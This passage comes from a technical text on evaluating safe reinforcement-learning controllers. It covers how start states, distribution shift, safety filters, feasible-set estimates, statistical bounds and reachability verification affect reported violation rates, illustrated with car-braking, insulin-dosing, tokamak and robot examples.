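In the reactor and robot studies, the system had the same dynamics in training and in the unaided tests. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, changed the system between training and testing. Their policy recommends insulin doses and meals to keep the blood glucose of simulated patients with diabetes between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin and how quickly they absorb food, and the policy cannot observe these differences directly.

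Kwon and colleagues tested eight safe-RL algorithms on three forms of diabetes and three age groups. They trained each policy on a single patient and tested it on nine others from the same group. Their safety targets included keeping glucose between the two limits more than 80% of the time (the *time in range*) and keeping a risk index below 5. In this index, low glucose counts as more dangerous than high glucose.

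Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on average on the training patients, but none of them did on the new patients. Their time in range dropped from 83–89% to 74–78%, and their risk index rose from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, had a time in range of only 37% on the training patients and did about as badly on the new ones.

Kwon and colleagues trained in one-day episodes and tested over seven days. They also ran the seven-day test on the training patients, so the longer episodes are unlikely to explain the gap.

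The experiment shows that a policy can meet its safety constraints in training and fail them in use, but it does not measure the effect of start states. A new patient changes what happens after every action, even if the first glucose reading is the same. The second section's bound on the deployment rate does not apply, because it assumes the system behaves identically in the test and in deployment. A patient's physiology would count as part of the start condition in So and colleagues' broad sense, which would make training on one patient an extremely narrow choice of start conditions. An evaluation should still report changes in starting glucose and changes of patient separately, because testing from more glucose levels in the same patient would not have revealed this failure.

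To protect new patients, Kwon and colleagues added a filter that adapts a prediction model to each patient's recent data. The filter predicts blood glucose for each of the policy's most probable actions and lowers an action's probability if the predicted glucose goes too low or too high. When glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the filter stops using predictions, recommends carbohydrates and blocks insulin.

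The filter improved most results, but by very different amounts. For patients with type 2 diabetes who use an insulin pump, it raised the time in range of one algorithm, PPO-Lag, from 79% to 93%. With type 1 diabetes, six algorithms gained 3 to 8 percentage points, while the other two lost slightly. Of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type, 17 had an average time in range above 80% with the filter, compared with three without it. For type 2 patients without a pump, the filter improved the time in range of three algorithms but also increased their swings in glucose.

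The filter did not fix the policies trained with PCPO, whose time in range stayed between 35% and 45%. It only adjusts the probabilities of the policy's own actions, so it helps little if the policy rarely proposes a good one. The reactor's supervisor does not have this limitation, because it can replace the policy's action with one from the backup table. But fixed override rules are not necessarily better. Kwon and colleagues also tested a rule-based filter, which often made control worse because its large insulin doses pushed glucose too low, triggering extra meals and then further swings.

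The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than the one for the reactor. Suppose the prediction model overestimates glucose by more than ε with probability at most α over the prediction period. If the filter permits only actions whose predicted glucose stays at least ε above the danger limit, a permitted action keeps actual glucose above that limit with probability at least 1 − α. Kwon and colleagues use a threshold of 80 mg/dL for a limit of 70, so ε is 10 mg/dL. The model's average error is about 3 mg/dL, but the guarantee depends on how often it overestimates a new patient's glucose by more than 10.

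This guarantee covers one decision and a limited period after it. The filter has no counterpart to the control invariant set, so nothing ensures that a safe action will still be available at the next decision. The filter also makes risky actions less likely but does not rule them out, and it switches off its predictive check between 60 and 80 mg/dL to avoid overreacting to noise. A patient whose glucose is in that range when the controller takes over therefore starts without this check.

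## Choosing test start states and comparing training regimes

To judge a controller separately from the ease of its start states, an evaluator has to choose the test start states before training begins. This requires knowing which states the controller will start from in deployment, and which of those any controller could handle.

### The deployment start region

In some systems another controller runs first and then hands over to the learned policy, which limits the states the policy can start from. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system for a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for fusion research. A traditional controller forms the plasma and holds its position and current. At a preset time, 0.0872 seconds into one of the experiments, the policy takes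 over and sets the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

Every training episode ran in a simulator and started from a plasma state at the handover time, which the researchers had reconstructed from an earlier experiment on the same machine. This start region is extremely narrow, but it matches deployment. The researchers also drew the plasma's resistivity, pressure and current profile at random for each episode, because they could not know the true values. The policies then controlled real plasmas without further tuning. An experiment with two separate plasmas in the vessel had a different handover state, so the researchers changed the simulated start state to match.

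These narrow starts are appropriate as long as the handover consistently produces similar plasmas. The handover happens at a preset time whatever the plasma's state, so the spread of start states depends on how consistently the traditional controller works. An operator can measure this spread by recording the state at every handover. A later project on the same machine, *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, trained over uncertain initial plasma conditions to plan how to shut the plasma down. Its plans worked in five consecutive high-performance discharges and in both attempts at a 20% higher plasma current, though the researchers urge caution because there were so few tests.

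An *interlock* does check the state, and blocks the handover unless certain conditions hold. Suppose an interlock lets the policy take over the car from the earlier sections only at d ≥ 50 m and v ≤ 20 m/s. If the distance sensor can read 5 m too high and the switch takes half a second, a car at 20 m/s may be only

50 − 5 − 10 = 35 m

from the obstacle when the policy first acts. The policy that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 m, so it crashes, although its violation rate from the interlock's nominal region is zero. Full braking needs 33 m and stops in time. The test region should therefore include every state in which the policy can first act, after sensor errors and delays.

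The evaluator should also report how often the interlock refuses a handover. A stricter interlock lowers the policy's violation rate by leaving the difficult states to the human driver, who may crash.

### Disturbances, restarts and later handovers

An interlock controls only the state at the handover. If another vehicle then cuts in 30 m ahead, the policy has to continue from that distance. For a policy whose actions depend only on the current state, this is the same task as an episode that starts 30 m from the obstacle. Test starts should therefore include the states that follow foreseeable disturbances.

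Restarts can be harder than the original start. In one of the tokamak experiments, the policy stretched the plasma into a tall shape in which vertical displacements grow at a rate of about 1,400 per second. If a restart of the control computer interrupted control for 5 milliseconds, a small displacement would grow exponentially to about 1,100 times its size. Tests from the handover state would not measure recovery from such an interruption. Handovers in the middle of a task can also be difficult. Lan and colleagues' humanoid, for example, failed from most of the states that other agents had passed through.

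Safety filters produce unusual states too. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), a paper on robot policies trained on demonstrations, points out that a filter's interventions can move the robot away from its normal behaviour, and that the policy must be able to continue from there. These states depend on the policy, the filter and the environment, so an evaluator has to collect them by running the system. For example, the evaluator can save the state after each intervention in a trial run and add it to the test starts.

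*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar mixture as a separate start-state distribution for evaluation, combining the usual start states with states from stored trajectories. However, the program uses this evaluation to decide when to stop training the filter. A final test needs its own start states, because training has already adapted to the first set.

A disturbance may also leave the system in a state that already breaks a constraint, such as 356 K in the reactor with a limit of 355 K. Such a state is infeasible by definition, but a good controller may still bring the temperature back down. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) note that minimising only the worst violation, as Yu and colleagues do outside the feasible set, does not ensure a return even where one is possible. Ganai, Gong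 and colleagues instead minimise the discounted sum of violations. They prove that, for deterministic systems and a discount factor close enough to 1, the optimal policy then returns to the feasible set whenever some policy can. When a test starts from a state that breaks a constraint, the evaluation should record the worst violation and the time until the system returns.

### Estimating the feasible set

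The next step is to find out which states in the deployment region are feasible. For systems with few state dimensions, *reachability analysis* on a grid can compute this directly. The program gives every grid point s the initial value V(s) = h(s), where h is positive if the state breaks the constraint. It then repeats the update

V(s) ← max{h(s), min over a of V(s′)},

where s′ is the state that follows s under action a, until the values stop changing. The feasible set consists of the points with V(s) ≤ 0.

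For example, when the car is 2 m from the obstacle and moving at 6 m/s, with h = −d and one-second time steps, the state's initial value is −2. Full braking stops the car after 3 m, 1 m past the obstacle, and weaker braking takes it further. The first update therefore raises the value to at least 1, and the state is infeasible.

A grid with 100 values per dimension needs 10,000 points for the car but 10¹² for a system with six dimensions. A neural network can learn the values from sampled data instead. The survey by Ganai and colleagues lists published results of this kind for systems with up to 112 state dimensions and for policies that use camera images. These figures show the size of the problems researchers have attempted, not the accuracy of the learned sets.

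In their 2022 work on reachability constraints, Yu and colleagues checked accuracy on a small problem, the *double integrator*. The policy sets the acceleration of a point moving along a line, with limits on its position and speed. The learned feasible set closely matched a numerical solution, but their largest tasks had no such solution for comparison.

The learned set may not be a suitable test region for other problems, despite the agreement on this one. The method learns the safety value of its current policy, using the update above without the minimum over actions, so the learned set describes where that policy is safe. This set matches the feasible set if the training starts contain the whole feasible set, as the first section explained. If a designer trains from restricted starts and then tests only within the learned set, the test leaves out the states from which the policy fails.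 An evaluator should use values that include the minimum over actions, or an estimate that does not depend on the policy under test.

A third option is to use either a strong reference controller, such as a slow planner that searches many action sequences, or all the trained policies together, as So and colleagues did in their experiments. Each run must be long enough to show any later violation. In one *FAITH* task, a push at the start of each episode unbalances a simulated humanoid robot, which must stay out of a protected area. Because the feasible set is unknown, *FAITH* separately analyses the starts from which every method failed, without calling them infeasible.

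The walking policy without any protection stayed safe in 21.53% of the push episodes, and the best method in 85.45%. The walking policy therefore failed in 78.47% of its episodes, and the best method in 14.55%. If both faced the same pushes, the walking policy failed where the best method stayed safe in at least 63.9% of all episodes.

In systems with randomness, feasibility is a matter of degree. Ganai and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with the probability that an episode from s breaks a constraint:

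φ(s) = max{1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise, E[φ(s′)]}.

If the car's brakes fail completely in one episode in 1,000, no policy can have a violation probability below 0.1% from a moving start, so no moving start is strictly feasible. An evaluator could instead include all starts from which the best known controller has a violation probability below a stated threshold, such as 1%, and report how far the tested policy's violation rate exceeds that controller's.

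### When the estimate is too small or too large

If the estimated feasible set is too small, the test misses avoidable crashes. Suppose the car can brake at up to 6 m/s², but the evaluator assumes a limit of 5 m/s². The estimated set is then d ≥ v²/10, which excludes every start that leads to an avoidable crash under the policy that brakes at 5 m/s². If the evaluator assumes 7 m/s² instead, the estimated set is d ≥ v²/14, which includes some starts where no controller could prevent a crash, and the test counts those crashes against the policy.

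| Estimated feasible set | Violation rate, 5 m/s² | Violation rate, 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| d ≥ v²/10 (too small) | 0% | 0% |
| d ≥ v²/12 (exact) | 6.7% | 0% |
| d ≥ v²/14 (too large) | 10.9% | 4.5% |

In one of Yu and colleagues' experiments, a simulated drone with two rotors had to follow a circle while staying between two heights. One comparison method used a *control barrier function*, a hand-designed formula that limits how fast the system may approach the constraint, and its estimate was far too small. At the climbing and descending speeds the researchers examined, its learned set contained no states, even in the middle of the permitted height range. The drone never broke the height limits, but it only moved horizontally and tracked the circle poorly. Test starts drawn from this set would all have little or no vertical speed.

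Learned values can also err in the other direction. Yu and colleagues and *FAITH* both train with a discounted update, which for the best action is

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), V(s′)}.

The result can never exceed the undiscounted value, because h(s) is at most max{h(s), V(s′)}. Take γ = 0.99 and a car 10 m from the obstacle that will overshoot by 5 cm even with the best braking. If the next state has the correct value of 0.05, the update gives

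0.01 × (−10) + 0.99 × 0.05 = −0.05,

so the state appears to be feasible although a collision is unavoidable. An exact solution of the discounted equation therefore makes the feasible set too large, if it is wrong at all. Errors in training the network can shift the boundary either way. *FAITH* describes its learned value as a practical estimate without a formal guarantee, and its boundary was close to the exact one in the states that the policy visited.

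An estimate also needs to be checked on the system under test, even if the original papers reported good results. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) reports that the methods of Yu and colleagues (2022) and Ganai and colleagues (2023) both had high violation probabilities in a grid world and a simulated car task. The comparison tested their policies, not their learned sets, but a policy that relies on an accurate set should have fewer violations.

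If the exact set is unknown, an evaluator can still find limits for the violation rate. Suppose the policy that brakes at 5 m/s² crashes from 300 of 1,000 starts across the whole rectangle of distances and speeds. A reference controller that brakes at 5.5 m/s² saves about 27 of them, which proves that those 27 were feasible. The tyres cannot deliver more than 6.5 m/s², which proves that about 231 were infeasible. The other 42 remain unknown. If all 42 are infeasible, the violation rate from feasible starts is

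27/(700 + 27) = 3.7%.

If all are feasible, it is

(27 + 42)/(700 + 27 + 42) = 9.0%.

The true rate of 6.7% lies between the two. A better reference controller or a tighter physical limit would narrow the range.

### Dividing the test starts by margin

Sampling start states uniformly from the feasible set places most tests far from danger. A more informative method is to divide the feasible set into *strata*, groups of states with a similar margin to the boundary, and test each stratum separately. For the car, the margin is the distance left after full braking, d − v²/12.

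| Margin | Share of the feasible set | Brakes at 3 m/s² | Brakes at 5 m/s² | Brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 6.7% | 82.8% | 61.5% | 0% |
| 5–15 m | 13.3% | 63.9% | 19.2% | 0% |
| Over 15 m | 80% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |

The policy that brakes at 5 m/s² has an overall crash rate of 6.7%, but it crashes from most starts with a margin below 5 m. Only about 67 of 1,000 uniform starts would fall in this stratum. The evaluator can run the same number of episodes in each stratum and then use the mixture formula from the second section to compute the overall crash rate for any start-state distribution.

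Margin alone does not identify every difficult start. On So and colleagues' circular track, the hardest starts required overtaking through a tight gap. Starts like these need their own stratum, as do states after disturbances and restarts. If the feasible set is an estimate, the stratum nearest its boundary should be wide enough to cover the likely error in the estimate.

Infeasible starts belong in a separate stratum with a different measure. *FAITH* does this for a double integrator whose starting position and speed are uniform between −1 and 1. The acceleration cannot exceed 1 and the position has to stay between −1 and 1, which makes one twelfth of the starts infeasible. Of the 4,096 sampled test starts, 350 were infeasible, close to the expected 341. For feasible starts, the researchers report the share of safe episodes, which was 100% for their method. For infeasible starts, they report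 the farthest the point went past the limit in each episode. This averaged 0.1499, the same as for the best possible controller.

The evaluator should save the list of test starts, with their strata and random seeds, before training begins. Otherwise, the evaluator may be tempted to reclassify a start as infeasible after a favoured policy fails from it. Training can use the same region but should draw its own starts.

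Choosing between saved versions of a policy requires another separate set of start states. *FAITH* picks the safest of three late versions from each training run on validation starts, then tests that version on different starts. This prevents the final figure from being inflated by choosing a version that happened to do well on the test starts. The figure still reflects both training and selection, so every method in a comparison needs the same selection rule.

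### Crossing training regions with test regions

Measuring how training starts affect a policy requires training from at least two start regions and testing each resulting policy from all the test regions. Suppose training from d ≥ 50 m and v ≤ 20 m/s produces a policy that brakes at 5 m/s², while training from the whole feasible set produces one that brakes at 6 m/s².

| Training starts | Test: restricted region | Test: feasible set | Test: whole rectangle |
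|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted region (learns 5 m/s²) | 0% | 6.7% | 30% |
| Feasible set (learns 6 m/s²) | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Each row shows one policy under different test starts. The first policy's failure rate rises from 0% to 30% across these tests, even though it brakes the same way in all of them. Each column compares the two policies on the same test, so differences within a column come from training. The policies don't differ on the restricted test, but they differ by 6.7 percentage points on the feasible set. The difference shrinks to 5 points on the whole rectangle because it includes infeasible starts, where both policies fail.

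If each policy were tested only on the region it was trained on, both would have a violation rate of 0% and would appear equally safe. A third policy trained and tested on the whole rectangle would have a rate of at least 25%, and would appear much worse even if it braked perfectly.

If both policies fail equally often from the feasible set, the training starts are probably not the cause, and the algorithm or the reward may be. If the policy from restricted training does as well everywhere, it has generalised, as happened with HalfCheetah in Reda and colleagues' experiments. Broad training can also make a policy worse on easy starts. Suppose broad training gives a violation rate of 1% everywhere, while restricted training gives 0% in the restricted region and 12% in the rest of the feasible set. Restricted training is then safer if fewer than 1/12 (8.3%) of deployment starts fall outside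 the restricted region.

These comparisons are valid only if nothing else differs between the rows. The reactor study could not isolate the effect of the starts because its penalty and state reset changed along with them. The following should stay the same:

- **Reward and penalties**, including when the penalty arrives.
- **Reset rule**, apart from the start region itself. If one program undoes unsafe steps, the other must do so under the same condition.
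- **Data budget.** Episodes from hard starts often end early in a crash, so equal numbers of episodes can mean unequal amounts of data. It is better to fix the number of simulated steps and to report the number of policy updates as well. So and colleagues attribute the poor results of one comparison method partly to its long episodes, which left fewer updates for the same number of steps.
- **Seeds and tuning.** Each region should get the same number of training runs and the same effort in choosing settings.

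The number of training runs matters because policies from identical settings can differ widely. In the reactor study, failure rates had a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points between runs. With three runs per region and a similar spread, the difference between two regions would have a standard error of

4.5 × √(2/3) = 3.7 points.

A true difference of 6.7 points would then be less than two standard errors and could easily go unnoticed. With 20 runs per region, the standard error falls to 1.4 points. Testing each policy in more episodes does not reduce this variation.

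The comparison by So and colleagues comes close to this design on the training side, because the methods differed mainly in their training starts. They compared the methods start by start. *Coverage gain* is the share of starts from which a method stays safe, out of those that at least one method solved but domain randomisation never did. *Coverage loss* is the share of starts from which the method fails, out of those that domain randomisation solved in at least one run. In the car example, moving from restricted to broad training gives a coverage gain of 100% and a coverage loss of zero.

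Coverage loss is biased against the method being tested because it compares single runs of that method with the best of several domain-randomisation runs. A single domain-randomisation run would also show a loss on this measure if the runs failed from different starts. A fair comparison should include that loss as a baseline.

### Testing with the safety filter on and off

If the deployed system has a safety filter, the evaluator should run the same test starts with the filter on and off. *FAITH* includes this comparison for one humanoid walking policy, using a filter that corrects the robot's walking speed and direction. It tests the filter at several gain settings, with higher gains making the filter less cautious. In the first task, the robot starts at rest outside the protected areas, so it could stay safe by standing still. The second task adds the push at the start.

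| Filter | Safe episodes, start at rest | Return, start at rest | Safe episodes, after a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% |
| On, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% |
| On, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% |
| On, gain 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% |

From rest, a gain of 1 seems the better choice, because it lowers safety by only 0.24 percentage points and preserves more of the return. After a push, the same change lowers safety by 6 points, so the choice of filter setting also depends on the start states. *FAITH*'s own filter was safe in 99.95% of episodes from rest and 85.45% after a push. Its 0.9-point lead over gain 0 after a push is close to the sampling error for 4,096 episodes each.

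As with the reactor, the complete system can be safe even if the policy has a high violation rate with the filter off. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) trains and deploys a policy with the same filter. If the filter prevents every violation and intervenes only when necessary, the method converges to the best safe policy. But as the previous section explained, a policy trained behind a filter may not learn to avoid unsafe actions, so it may choose them when the filter is off.

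Other policies learn to rely on the filter less. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots playing a competitive game train with the filter on and learn tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. The method still requires the same filter in deployment. The test with the filter off shows what would happen if the filter failed or were replaced.

A filter can also work badly with a policy trained without it. *FAITH* reports results from a simulated car task in which the filter was on during testing. Training the policy without the filter's corrections lowered the average return from 19.20 to 8.96 and the share of safe episodes from 100% to 98.44%. An evaluation should therefore state whether the filter was on during training and during testing.

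Counting interventions shows how much a safe result depends on the filter. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most filters let an action through if its safety margin is above a threshold, and otherwise replace it or move it to a nearby allowed action. With these filters, an intervention is a step on which the executed action differs from the proposed one. *FAITH*'s filter is a neural network that adds a correction to every action, so the evaluator has to choose how large a correction must be to count as an intervention. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* searches for a safe action close to the proposed one and uses a backup policy if it finds none. Uses of the backup policy are worth counting separately because they show how often the search failed.

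Suppose an ideal filter for the car applies full braking only when the car reaches the boundary of the feasible set. With uniform starts from the feasible set, the policy that brakes at 5 m/s² then never crashes, but the filter intervenes in 6.7% of episodes. For the gentle policy, which brakes at 3 m/s², the filter intervenes in 27.4%. When episodes start in the restricted region, these rates fall to 0% and 2.2%, so the evaluator should report the intervention rate for each stratum.

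### What to report

The table shows a report for the policy that brakes at 5 m/s².

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Start rule in training | Uniform over d ≥ 50 m and v ≤ 20 m/s, no state resets |
| Start rule in the test | Uniform within each margin stratum, list fixed before training |
| Deployment start region | States in which the policy can first act, and what enforces the limits |
| Feasible set | d ≥ v²/12, exact |
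| Violation rate per stratum | 61.5% (0–5 m), 19.2% (5–15 m), 0% (over 15 m) |
| Coverage | 93% of the feasible set, by area in distance and speed |
| Safety filter | Off: 6.7% violations. On: 0%, with interventions in 6.7% of episodes |
| Worst start | 75 m at 30 m/s: impact at 12 m/s, though full braking would stop the car |

The evaluator should describe the start rule precisely enough for someone else to draw the same starts, and should report how many starts the program rejected and how many episodes it discarded. The evaluator should also report the number of episodes in each stratum and the results of every training run, so that readers can see how much the rates vary. Coverage needs a stated scale, because measuring in equal steps of speed gives a different area from measuring in equal steps of kinetic energy. For the worst starts, the evaluator should publish the exact states and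 seeds, so that anyone with a better controller can run it from the same states and check whether the failures were avoidable.

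## What zero observed violations show, and how to look for failing start states

If a policy's true violation rate is p and test episodes are independent, the probability of observing no violations in N episodes is (1 − p)^N. For example, a policy with a violation rate of 1% has a 37% chance of showing no violations in a 100-episode test.

### An upper bound from N clean episodes

The 95% upper bound is the violation rate at which a clean test would have a probability of only 5%:

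(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

Since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, the bound is close to 3/N when N is large.

| Episodes without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The 95% describes how often the method works. A policy whose rate is above the bound would pass the test less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this policy's rate is below the bound. That chance also depends on how common bad policies are.

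The usual formula for a standard error, √(r(1 − r)/N), is useless here because an observed rate of r = 0 gives an error of zero for any N. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) proves that a valid bound based on the sample's variance needs an extra term that stays positive when the variance is zero, because a sample with no variation can come from a distribution whose mean cost is above the safety threshold.

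The same reasoning works when there are some violations. After observing k violations, the evaluator can solve for the violation rate at which the probability of seeing k or fewer would be 5%. One violation in 1,000 episodes gives an upper bound of 0.47%, and two give 0.63%. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) treats each run of a robot policy as a success or a failure with an unknown probability, and looks for the lower bound that underestimates the success rate by as little as possible.

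The bound requires independent episodes, so it does not apply to 1,000 identical runs from one start state.

The bound also requires that the evaluator choose the policy before seeing the test results. Suppose a team tests 20 policies that each have a true violation rate of 0.3%, with 1,000 episodes per policy. Each policy has a 5% chance of showing no violations, so the chance that at least one shows none is 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%. If the team reports only that policy, the 0.30% bound is misleading. Replacing 0.05 with 0.05/20 raises the bound to 0.6%, which covers all 20 policies together.

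### Too few starts where the failures are

The bound applies only to the start-state distribution used in the test. If the car that brakes at 5 m/s² is tested only from the restricted region (d ≥ 50 m and v ≤ 20 m/s), the bound approaches zero as the number of episodes grows, even though the car crashes from some start states outside that region.

Adding a few outside starts may not be enough. Suppose the evaluator copies the deployment mixture from the second section, in which 2% of the starts fall uniformly in the rest of the feasible set. About 20 of 1,000 episodes then begin there. If none of these 20 ends in a crash, the upper bound for the outside starts is 13.9%. The true rate there is 12%, and the chance of seeing no crash in 20 episodes is

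0.88^20 = 8%.

The bound for the whole test is still correct, since the violation rate in deployment, 0.24%, is below 0.30%. But the bound depends on the mix of start states. If the share of outside starts later rises to 10%, the violation rate becomes 1.2%, four times the bound.

Sampling each stratum separately solves this problem. With 500 episodes in the restricted region and 500 in the rest of the feasible set, the policy would crash about 60 times, and the chance of seeing no crashes is less than one in 10^27. If a policy has no crashes in either stratum, the upper bound on its crash rate is 0.6% in each. For both bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, the evaluator replaces 0.05 with 0.025, which raises each bound to 0.74%.

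This bound is looser than 0.30% for the original mixture because fewer episodes begin in the common region, but it holds for any mixture of the two strata, as long as the starts within each stratum are uniform. A stratum can still contain a small group of failing starts that 500 episodes are likely to miss.

### Searching for failing starts

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures. König and colleagues tested a CartPole policy that failed from 12 of 10^8 sampled start states. At that rate, a test of 1,000 episodes has about a 0.01% chance of including a failing start, and it would take about 25 million episodes to have a 95% chance of finding one.

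A directed search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next start. To do this, it needs a graded measure of danger, because a record of crashes and non-crashes gives no direction until the first crash. The worst constraint value along a trajectory, V(s), is a suitable measure. For the car that brakes at 5 m/s²,

V(s) = v²/10 − d.

When the car starts 60 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, the value is −20, meaning it stops 20 m before the obstacle. Starting 1 m closer raises the value by 1, and starting 1 m/s faster raises it by 4.1. An optimisation program that compares neighbouring start states therefore moves towards fast starts close to the obstacle.

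Without a restriction, the search would end at 0 m and 30 m/s, where no controller could prevent a violation. The evaluator should therefore limit the search to the feasible set, d ≥ v²/12. On the boundary of this set, V(s) = v²/10 − v²/12 = v²/60, which is largest at 30 m/s. The search then ends at 75 m and 30 m/s, the worst start in the previous section's example report.

A neural-network policy may have many separate groups of failing starts, so the evaluator has to repeat the search from different initial guesses. The evaluator can also train a second network to propose difficult starts. Robust adversarial RL, one of the older methods in So and colleagues' comparison, does this during training. For a test, the evaluator would keep the tested policy fixed and train only the second network.

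A failing start proves that the policy is unsafe from that state. But the share of searched starts that fail is not a violation rate, because the search favours dangerous states. A search that finds no failures does not put an upper bound on the violation rate either, since a different search might find some.

Rare-event sampling can produce both failing starts and a rate. The evaluator draws the starts from a distribution q that favours dangerous states, and corrects for this by weighting each failure:

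R_dep ≈ (1/N) × Σ c(s_i) × p_dep(s_i)/q(s_i),

where c(s_i) is 1 if the episode from s_i has a violation and 0 otherwise. In the car example, q could place half of the starts outside the restricted region, where deployment places 2%. Each crash there gets a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. With 60 crashes in 1,000 episodes, the estimate is 60 × 0.04/1,000 = 0.24%, which is the correct deployment rate.

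The standard error is about 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.15 for 1,000 episodes drawn from the deployment distribution. That ordinary test would need more than 25 times as many episodes for the same precision. But q must include every part of the deployment region where the policy can fail, or the estimate will be too low.

### Guarantees from sampled trajectories

A search for dangerous starts can be combined with a probabilistic guarantee. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, do this for policies that control a system from camera images:

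1. They train a policy with PPO from uniformly drawn starts.
2. A neural network called a *variational autoencoder* learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers, with similar lists for similar images.
3. They run 1,000 episodes and label each trajectory as safe or unsafe.
4. A program fits two boundaries around the safe states in the compressed space, one strict and one lenient. The states between the boundaries are *tentatively unsafe*.
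5. The program finds the start states of the trajectories that passed through or near tentatively unsafe states, and training continues from those starts.

The search therefore selects from starts the program has already tried. It can make difficult starts more frequent, but it cannot find a failing start outside the original start region.

In CartPole, the lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation were 21% and 48% after the initial training, and 10% and 15% after further training from the selected starts. The same amount of further training with ordinary PPO gave 21% and 43%. In Ant, the selected starts gave 9% and 18%, against 20% and 45% with ordinary PPO. These figures are means over several training runs, and the smaller differences from other methods are hard to judge without the spread between runs. Even after training from the selected starts, the CartPole policy may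 still fail in 15% of episodes, which is far from safe.

The guarantee uses a theorem from *scenario optimisation*, a method that replaces a condition on all possible trajectories with a condition on a random sample of them. Suppose k of N sampled trajectories break the constraint, and the boundary has m adjustable parameters. The true violation probability then exceeds ε with probability at most δ if

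C(k + m − 1, k) × Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k + m − 1 and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With no violations and one parameter, this reduces to (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, the same bound as for N clean test episodes. More parameters raise the bound, because a flexible boundary can fit the sample by chance. For 1,000 clean trajectories and δ = 0.001, ε is 0.7% with one parameter and 1.5% with five.

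Prashant and Easwaran calculate their bounds with a simpler formula that they derive from the theorem:

ε ≥ (1/N) × (k + m − 1 + √(2(k + m − 1) ln(1/δ))).

With no violations and one parameter, this formula gives zero even for ten trajectories, which contradicts the theorem. With five parameters, it gives 1.1% instead of 1.5%. Anyone who wants to use the guarantee should solve the theorem's inequality numerically.

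The guarantee also assumes that every start state is safe. Prashant and Easwaran consider this reasonable, partly because a designer can remove an unsafe start from the training distribution. If an evaluator removed unsafe starts from the test, the bound would improve even though the policy had not. Removing starts from the test is legitimate only if they are infeasible (see the first section).

Another assumption is that trajectories from each start have the same distribution in training and in deployment. This would not hold for Kwon and colleagues' new patients, who respond differently to the same insulin dose. The bound also depends on how often each start occurs, so a new start-state distribution requires a new sample. The second training phase uses different starts, so the pairs of bounds from before and after it are comparable only if both samples of trajectories came from the same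 start-state distribution.

### Checking a whole start region at once

*Reachability verification* calculates where a policy can take the system from every start state in a region, including the infinitely many that testing leaves out. At each step, it computes a set containing every state the system could reach next and checks whether any state in that set violates a constraint.

For example, suppose the car starts between 50 and 60 m from the obstacle at 18 to 20 m/s, and the policy brakes at 5 m/s². The program represents the possible states as a box, with one range for distance and one for speed. Each second, until the car is close to stopping, it loses 5 m/s and travels v − 2.5 metres, where v is its speed in m/s at the start of that second.

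| Time | Distance to the obstacle | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 to 60 m | 18 to 20 m/s |
| 1 s | 32.5 to 44.5 m | 13 to 15 m/s |
| 2 s | 20 to 34 m | 8 to 10 m/s |
| 3 s | 12.5 to 28.5 m | 3 to 5 m/s |
| 4 s | 10 to 27.6 m | 0 m/s |

The car therefore stops at least 10 m before the obstacle from every start in the box. This proof holds if the equations describe the car correctly.

The boxes include states that the car can't reach. After one second, the box includes a car at 32.5 m and 13 m/s. But only a car that started at 50 m and 20 m/s can be at 32.5 m by then, and its speed is 15 m/s. These extra states do no harm in this example. In others, an unreachable state may lead to a violation in the calculation, and the program then rejects a safe policy, but a "safe" verdict is still proof that the policy is safe.

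The program can also miss violations between time steps if it checks only the states at those steps. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drone that briefly leaves its safe corridor and returns before the next step. The paper's method also encloses all the states between steps.

### High returns without a safety proof

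VESPA, a program by König and colleagues, verifies *decision trees*, which choose an action through a series of comparisons such as "is the pole angle below 0.01?". Each comparison cuts a box of states parallel to its sides, so VESPA can divide the box exactly into smaller boxes with one action each.

König and colleagues selected six CartPole policies with an average return of at least 490 out of 500 over 30 episodes. CartPole gives one point for each step before a failure, so these policies almost never failed in ordinary tests. VESPA could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps from the default start region. For one policy, it proved safety for only 27 steps.

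Some of these verdicts may be false alarms, and the program sometimes ran out of memory, so they do not show that all six policies are unsafe. In a separate check on 18 policies, the researchers took the part of the start region that produced the first apparent violation and divided it into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes passed the step at which the original box had failed. The number of proved steps therefore depends partly on the precision of the calculation.

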